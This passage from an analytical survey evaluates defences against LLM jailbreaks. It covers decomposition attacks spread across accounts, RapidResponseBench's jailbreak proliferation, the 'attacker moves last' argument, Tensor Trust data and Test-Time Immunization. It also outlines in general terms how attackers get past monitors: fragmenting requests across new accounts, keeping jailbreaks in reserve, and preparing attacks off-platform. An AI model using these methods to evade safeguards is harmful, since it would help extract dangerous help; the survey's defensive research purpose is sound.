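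In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the operator has no reliable account information. They trained a model to place fragments of the same harmful task close together, even if the fragments have different subjects. TwinGate compares each new request with every earlier one and blocks it if the model places the two too close together. A second model recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and gives them the same decision as before, which limits false alarms. They report that TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks, on average at about the third fragment, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

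Four months later, a team with the same lead author published a much less favourable test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse, which break down into 365 pieces of code, and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. A defence could refuse at most 1% of these lookalike requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

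Under these limits, an adapted TwinGate and a monitor modelled on the one that searches across accounts blocked nothing, and every attack succeeded. The best realistic defence left the ASR at 97.6%. The test was harsher than the earlier ones. No one had claimed that the original cross-account monitor could reach an FPR as low as 0.5%, and the tested version of TwinGate cut long requests short, which may have weakened it.

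Stateful defenses fail in large part because unrelated users can look the same as one attacker. Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful program. The accounts might belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The operator's records are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only those records must treat both cases the same way. Understanding the requests better cannot help, because the cases differ in whether one person receives all three answers.

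Sun and colleagues turn this into a formula for an ideal defender facing an attacker who tries each request once:

lowest possible ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the expected number of lookalike requests that the defender blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In the simplest case, each of the 365 pieces has one benign lookalike, and the defender can stop each of the 91 tasks by blocking one of its pieces. D is then 91, so the defender must block 25% of the lookalikes to stop every task and 12.5% to stop half of them.

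The defender can refuse far fewer lookalike requests if honest users are recognisable. If lookalikes come from established accounts and attacks come from new ones, the defender can stop all single-attempt attacks by refusing 0.8% of lookalikes. If everyone uses new accounts, it has to refuse 17.5%.

Even in the favourable case, retries raise the lowest possible ASR within the 1% limit from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Part of the increase arises because honest users also try again when refused, and each new refusal uses up more of the 1%. If the limit counts each honest user once, the formula gives the same ASR however many attempts there are. A reworded request from a new account usually got past the practical defences.

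The 1% limit on refusing lookalikes is also a choice. A monitor that covered all accounts and had a perfect list of which request supplies which piece stopped every attack but refused 22% of lookalikes. If lookalikes were 1 in 1,000 benign requests, that would be about 0.02% of all benign requests, less than Anthropic's weapons classifiers refuse. No operator has such a list, and the refusals would mostly affect people in a few occupations. But the result depends on how common lookalikes are, which Sun and colleagues say they cannot measure with their constructed traffic.

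### What a history costs the defender

Several people may share one account, as in a university laboratory or a company that builds a product on a model, and their harmless requests can together resemble an attack. Magnet's permanent inventory makes this worse over time, since a large enough group may eventually collect most of the components on some list. The operator could delete entries after a month, but then a patient attacker could wait a month between fragments.

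The storage a monitor needs depends on what it keeps. A list of 30 requests per user takes little space. TwinGate keeps two vectors (lists of numbers) for every request anyone has sent. The prototype stored each kind of vector on a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. If a vector had 768 numbers of two bytes each, that would be room for about 26 million requests, and a service with 100 million requests a day would fill it in about six hours. The operator could add hardware or delete old vectors, but deletion again helps attackers who wait. The monitor that groups conversations uses memory in proportion to the number of groups, which grows more slowly.

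These designs also differ in how much they intrude on users' privacy. The monitor in BSD keeps the text of each user's most suspicious requests, which for an honest person could include questions about an illness or a crime they have suffered. The monitor across accounts has a language model read such requests from several people together. Magnet has to read every answer, but it needs to keep only a list of components for each user. Of the three, Magnet would be the easiest to reconcile with an operator's promise not to keep business customers' data.

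Making accounts harder to get would help all the per-user monitors. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger payment or identity checks, like those banks use, and note that switching between accounts may look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses. Any of these links can be wrong, since a family may share a card and thousands of students may share a network. Identity checks would also exclude some honest users who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. An attacker with 12 fragments would need at most 12 accounts that the operator cannot connect, so the value of the checks depends on how much those accounts cost.

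## RapidResponseBench: a defence that is updated after each new attack

None of the filters and monitors described so far stops every attack, so an operator also needs a plan for what to do after one succeeds. In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed making that plan the main defence. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and suggested watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking others of the same kind. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defence blocks a kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it.

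The weekly self-training in JailbreaksOverTime also updates a filter, but it trains on the filter's own labels for all incoming prompts, whereas rapid response starts from a handful of jailbreaks that have already worked.

### Making a thousand jailbreaks from one

A filter trained on a single jailbreak may learn its exact wording and miss the next version. Peng and colleagues address this with "jailbreak proliferation", in which a language model summarises the strategy of an observed jailbreak and writes new prompts that apply that strategy to other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 such prompts for each strategy and trained a filter on them and an equal number of harmless prompts.

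Some of the generated prompts were poor copies. In one printed example, the model should have written a disguised request for help breaking into a network, but the decoded text is a much milder question about secure access.

The generated prompts were still very useful. When the researchers trained the filter on one observed jailbreak per strategy, repeated many times, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 12% across the tests. With 1,000 generated prompts per strategy, it was about 1.3%. The choice of model to generate the prompts mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the ASR by about 40%, though some of the steps in between raised it.

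### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has six attack strategies, including automated rewriting, gradual conversations and encoded requests. Each strategy also has a variant, which might use a different encoding or a longer prompt. The researchers used separate sets of 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defender, to test the same strategies and to test the variants, so the defender never saw the test requests.

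They compared five ways of using the observed jailbreaks and the generated copies:

| Defence | What it does with the jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains an input filter, Llama Guard 2, on them |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that match them |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the input filter the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt |
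| Defence prompt | Adds text to the user's prompt that neutralised a similar jailbreak |

The researchers tested the defences on GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To measure how the defences affected honest users, they counted refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that JailbreaksOverTime also uses.

Guard fine-tuning did best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the ASR by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered variants. These reductions are relative to the ASR before the update. If both test sets started from the same ASR, the 1.3% average implies that it was roughly 40% before the update and that about 2.5% of the altered attacks still succeeded afterwards. The share of the original ASR that remained was 16 times as large for altered attacks as for unaltered ones.

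The regex defence shows why the altered variants are worth testing. After one example per strategy, it also cut the ASR on the same strategies more than 15-fold, but it did much worse on the altered variants. A text pattern can match the wording of a jailbreak without capturing what makes it work.

All five methods refused more harmless requests than before, though the increase was very small for guard fine-tuning. This result probably makes the filter look slightly better than it is. Its harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues think it partly adapted to that source. Their sample also left out messages that moderation tools had marked as inappropriate, so it would contain few of the harmless but alarming questions that are hardest for filters to classify.

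### Nobody attacked the updated filter

The altered variants simulate attackers who change a jailbreak after the operator blocks it. But Peng and colleagues chose the changes in advance, and nobody sent prompts to the updated filter, saw which ones it blocked, and tried something else.

The researchers did adapt one strategy to the original filter. That filter had stopped the ordinary version of the attack every time, but a slightly modified version worked on two of the three models. They did not try anything similar after the update, so the benchmark cannot show whether an equally small change would have defeated the new filter.

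In the "purple" experiment by Kim and colleagues, the retrained models resisted strings from the earlier attack but not a new run of it. A defence that is updated after each new attack may fail in the same way.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the rapid response method may be able to exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, have since shown that such attackers can corrupt the updated filter, making it miss jailbreaks or block harmless requests.

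### Who moves last

In rapid response, an attacker uses a jailbreak, the operator observes it and updates the filter, and the attacker then looks for a new jailbreak. RapidResponseBench tests the defence just after the update, before the attacker has responded to it.

The effect of the order can be written as an inequality. If a is an attack and D is a defence that the operator could deploy, then

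max over a of [min over D of ASR(a, D)] ≤ min over D of [max over a of ASR(a, D)].

On the left, the operator chooses the defence after seeing the attack, while on the right, the attacker chooses the attack after the operator has fixed the defence. The attacker always does at least as well by moving last as by moving first.

The difference can be large. Suppose an operator can train a filter against any one of three strategies, and training cuts that strategy's ASR to 1% but leaves the other two at 40%. The filter is equally good whoever moves last, but the ASR is 1% if the operator does and 40% if the attacker does.

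A real operator would keep the old training data and add to it, so the filter could eventually cover all three strategies. The outcome then depends on whether attackers can keep finding new ones, and how quickly. If attackers need s days to find a working jailbreak after each update, and the operator needs r days to observe and block it, a working jailbreak exists for a fraction

r / (r + s)

of the time.

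According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four people who passed all eight questions in the company's public challenge took an average of 50 hours each, or about six working days. The company says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days. As a rough estimate, with s = 6, a working jailbreak would exist 14% of the time if the response took one day and 63% of the time if it took ten.

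The true share could be much lower, because most participants in the challenge never passed all eight questions, and those who did had help from a grader. It could also be higher, because many people can search for jailbreaks at the same time. The estimate mainly shows that the operator's speed can matter as much as the quality of the filter.

An evaluator could let the attacker respond to each update by giving red-teamers the updated filter and a fixed number of queries. The operator would use any jailbreak they found in the next update, and the process would repeat for several rounds. If each new jailbreak took more queries to find than the one before, the updates would be making attacks harder, whereas a constant number would mean that they were only fixing the individual weaknesses already found.

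### Evidence from attackers who could respond

In the online game Tensor Trust, real people could react to a changed defence. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, then tried to break into one another's accounts with prompt injections. Each player could read every attack on their own account. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

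When an attack succeeded and the account's owner returned within a week, the owner changed the defence 78% of the time. Attacks with similar wording then succeeded against that owner 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other defenders. This evidence is better than a test on fixed prompts in one respect, because the attackers were free to respond. However, the figure covers only attacks worded like the one that had worked, and excludes any different approaches attackers may have switched to. Like RapidResponseBench, it therefore shows that repairs helped against the same kind of attack.

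People who see an attack can also help spread it. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that the player had not received. An operator who sends full jailbreaks to other companies to help them update their filters therefore also creates more working copies. Chen and colleagues suggest a test of reports that describe the technique without giving the complete text.

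Defenders did worse in experiments on software repair. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way round it.

The rounds were not independent, because the same agents continued from one to the next. The attacker could also read the repair, while a jailbreaker usually cannot read a company's updated filter. The 115 wins are therefore a poor estimate of how often a jailbreaker would succeed, but they show how a repair can pass a test on the old attack and fail against the next one.

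### Test-Time Immunization

*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) updates the model itself instead of a separate input filter. A detector checks each finished answer. If it finds a jailbreak, the system pairs the prompt with a refusal and immediately trains the model on the pair. The system also trains it on ordinary questions so that it doesn't start refusing everything. The detector reads one of the model's middle layers and the training changes only later ones, so the updates don't disturb the detector.

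The system learned quickly when the attack stayed the same. Yu and colleagues tested three small open models on an attack that hides part of the request in an image. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time. With the updates, the ASR was between 0.6% and 1.8% over the whole test, and zero in the second half. The models learned to refuse this attack from fewer than ten examples.

The protection did not always carry over to other attacks. After the researchers trained a model against this attack and stopped the updates, a more complex image attack succeeded in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 99.8% without any defence. Training on the more complex attack gave complete protection against the simpler one, so the order in which attacks arrive affects how well the model is prepared for later ones.

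With the updates left on, the model learned to resist the new attack, but only after some attempts had succeeded. In a test with 500 attempts of each type, 33 of the more complex attacks (6.6%) succeeded. When the simpler attack was then used again, it never succeeded, so the model had not forgotten its earlier training.

Yu and colleagues used fixed collections of attacks and did not revise any prompts after the model changed. They also counted an attack as successful unless the answer began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". The training teaches the model to give refusals, so a model that learned the opening words but then answered the question would still appear safe.

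False alarms could also cause more damage here than in an ordinary filter, because the system trains the model to refuse the prompts it flags. In one test on Llama 2, where half the prompts were jailbreaks, the detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%. If only 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, the same rate would add about ten harmless prompts to the refusal examples for every jailbreak. Training on ordinary questions might limit the harm. Yu and colleagues report stable results with several proportions of jailbreaks, but a public chatbot would need a test with a realistic proportion.

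### The operator has to see the attack

Rapid response cannot begin until the operator knows that a jailbreak has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise harmful answers after sending them, even if checking them beforehand would be too slow or expensive. The benchmark gives the defender at least one successful example of every attack strategy, so it does not test what happens if the operator misses a strategy.

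Anthropic adopted rapid response, including jailbreak proliferation, in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists several sources of observed attacks. The company checks conversations afterwards with classifiers that can be slower and more accurate than the ones that block answers, runs a bug bounty, and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. A jailbreak could escape all three if its discoverer kept it private and the classifiers failed to flag the answers.

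Peng and colleagues say that monitoring will work better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. This assumption seems plausible for jailbreaks that people share online for fun. It is less certain for someone with a serious plan, who has good reason to keep a working method secret.

Such a person may also leave little evidence while developing the attack. In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) tested models from that year and found that an attacker who did most of the preparation elsewhere needed to send very few requests that a detector would recognise as jailbreaks. The operator may then have no chance to observe the attack until it succeeds.

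An attacker could also keep several jailbreaks in reserve and switch to the next one after each update. In that case, s in the earlier formula would be close to zero until the reserve ran out. An update would still stop people who had copied the first jailbreak, so rapid response is likely to work better against them than against the people who discover new methods.

### Why harms that need many requests suit this defence

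A late response can still prevent harm if the attacker needs more answers. Suppose that a harmful project needs k successful answers, that the operator notices each one with probability q, and that the operator blocks the jailbreak immediately after noticing it. The attacker gets all k answers if the operator misses the first k − 1. If the chances are independent, the probability of this is

(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹.

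| Successful answers needed | Operator notices 2% | Operator notices 10% | Operator notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 83% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

If an attacker needs only one answer, better monitoring makes no difference, because the operator can respond only after the attacker has it. But even a monitor that detects one in ten answers would usually give the operator time to act against an attacker who needs 50.

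The calculation is optimistic in two ways. A monitor that misses a jailbreak once will probably miss it again, so the chances are not really independent. The operator also cannot respond immediately. Someone who asks 50 questions in one afternoon will finish long before an update that takes five days. The calculation therefore applies only to an attacker who needs many answers over a period longer than the operator's response time.

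Anthropic expects the most serious weapons projects to meet both conditions, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. Its public challenge offers some support for the idea that attackers need sustained access. Even participants who had answers to seven of the eight questions took at least three more hours to get the last answer. Each failed attempt would give a monitor more evidence.

But Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, and says its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm. They add that rapid response would work better if people usually tried new jailbreaks on minor requests first, such as getting the model to swear, because the operator could then block the method before anyone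 used it for something dangerous.

### Rapid response in 2026

Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI has proposed similar methods that use AI agents. The case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows in more detail how a company responded to a new jailbreak. Anthropic says that before the model's launch, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

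Researchers at Amazon later found a way round the safeguards, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster in *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). The controls took effect on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

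ThreatCluster reports that Anthropic added a classifier that, by Anthropic's own figure, blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the bypass. Like the 99.6% in RapidResponseBench, this figure is for an attack the defender had already seen, so it does not show how well the classifier would work against someone who changed the attack in response. Suspending the model also prevented people from using the bypass for 19 days, a protection that an operator lacks if it keeps its service running while it prepares an update.

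Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends partly on how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak, and one that is already public gets the highest mark on that measure. Assessors can also raise the overall rating if the company has no fix it could deploy soon. Both factors affect how much harm people could do before an update arrives.
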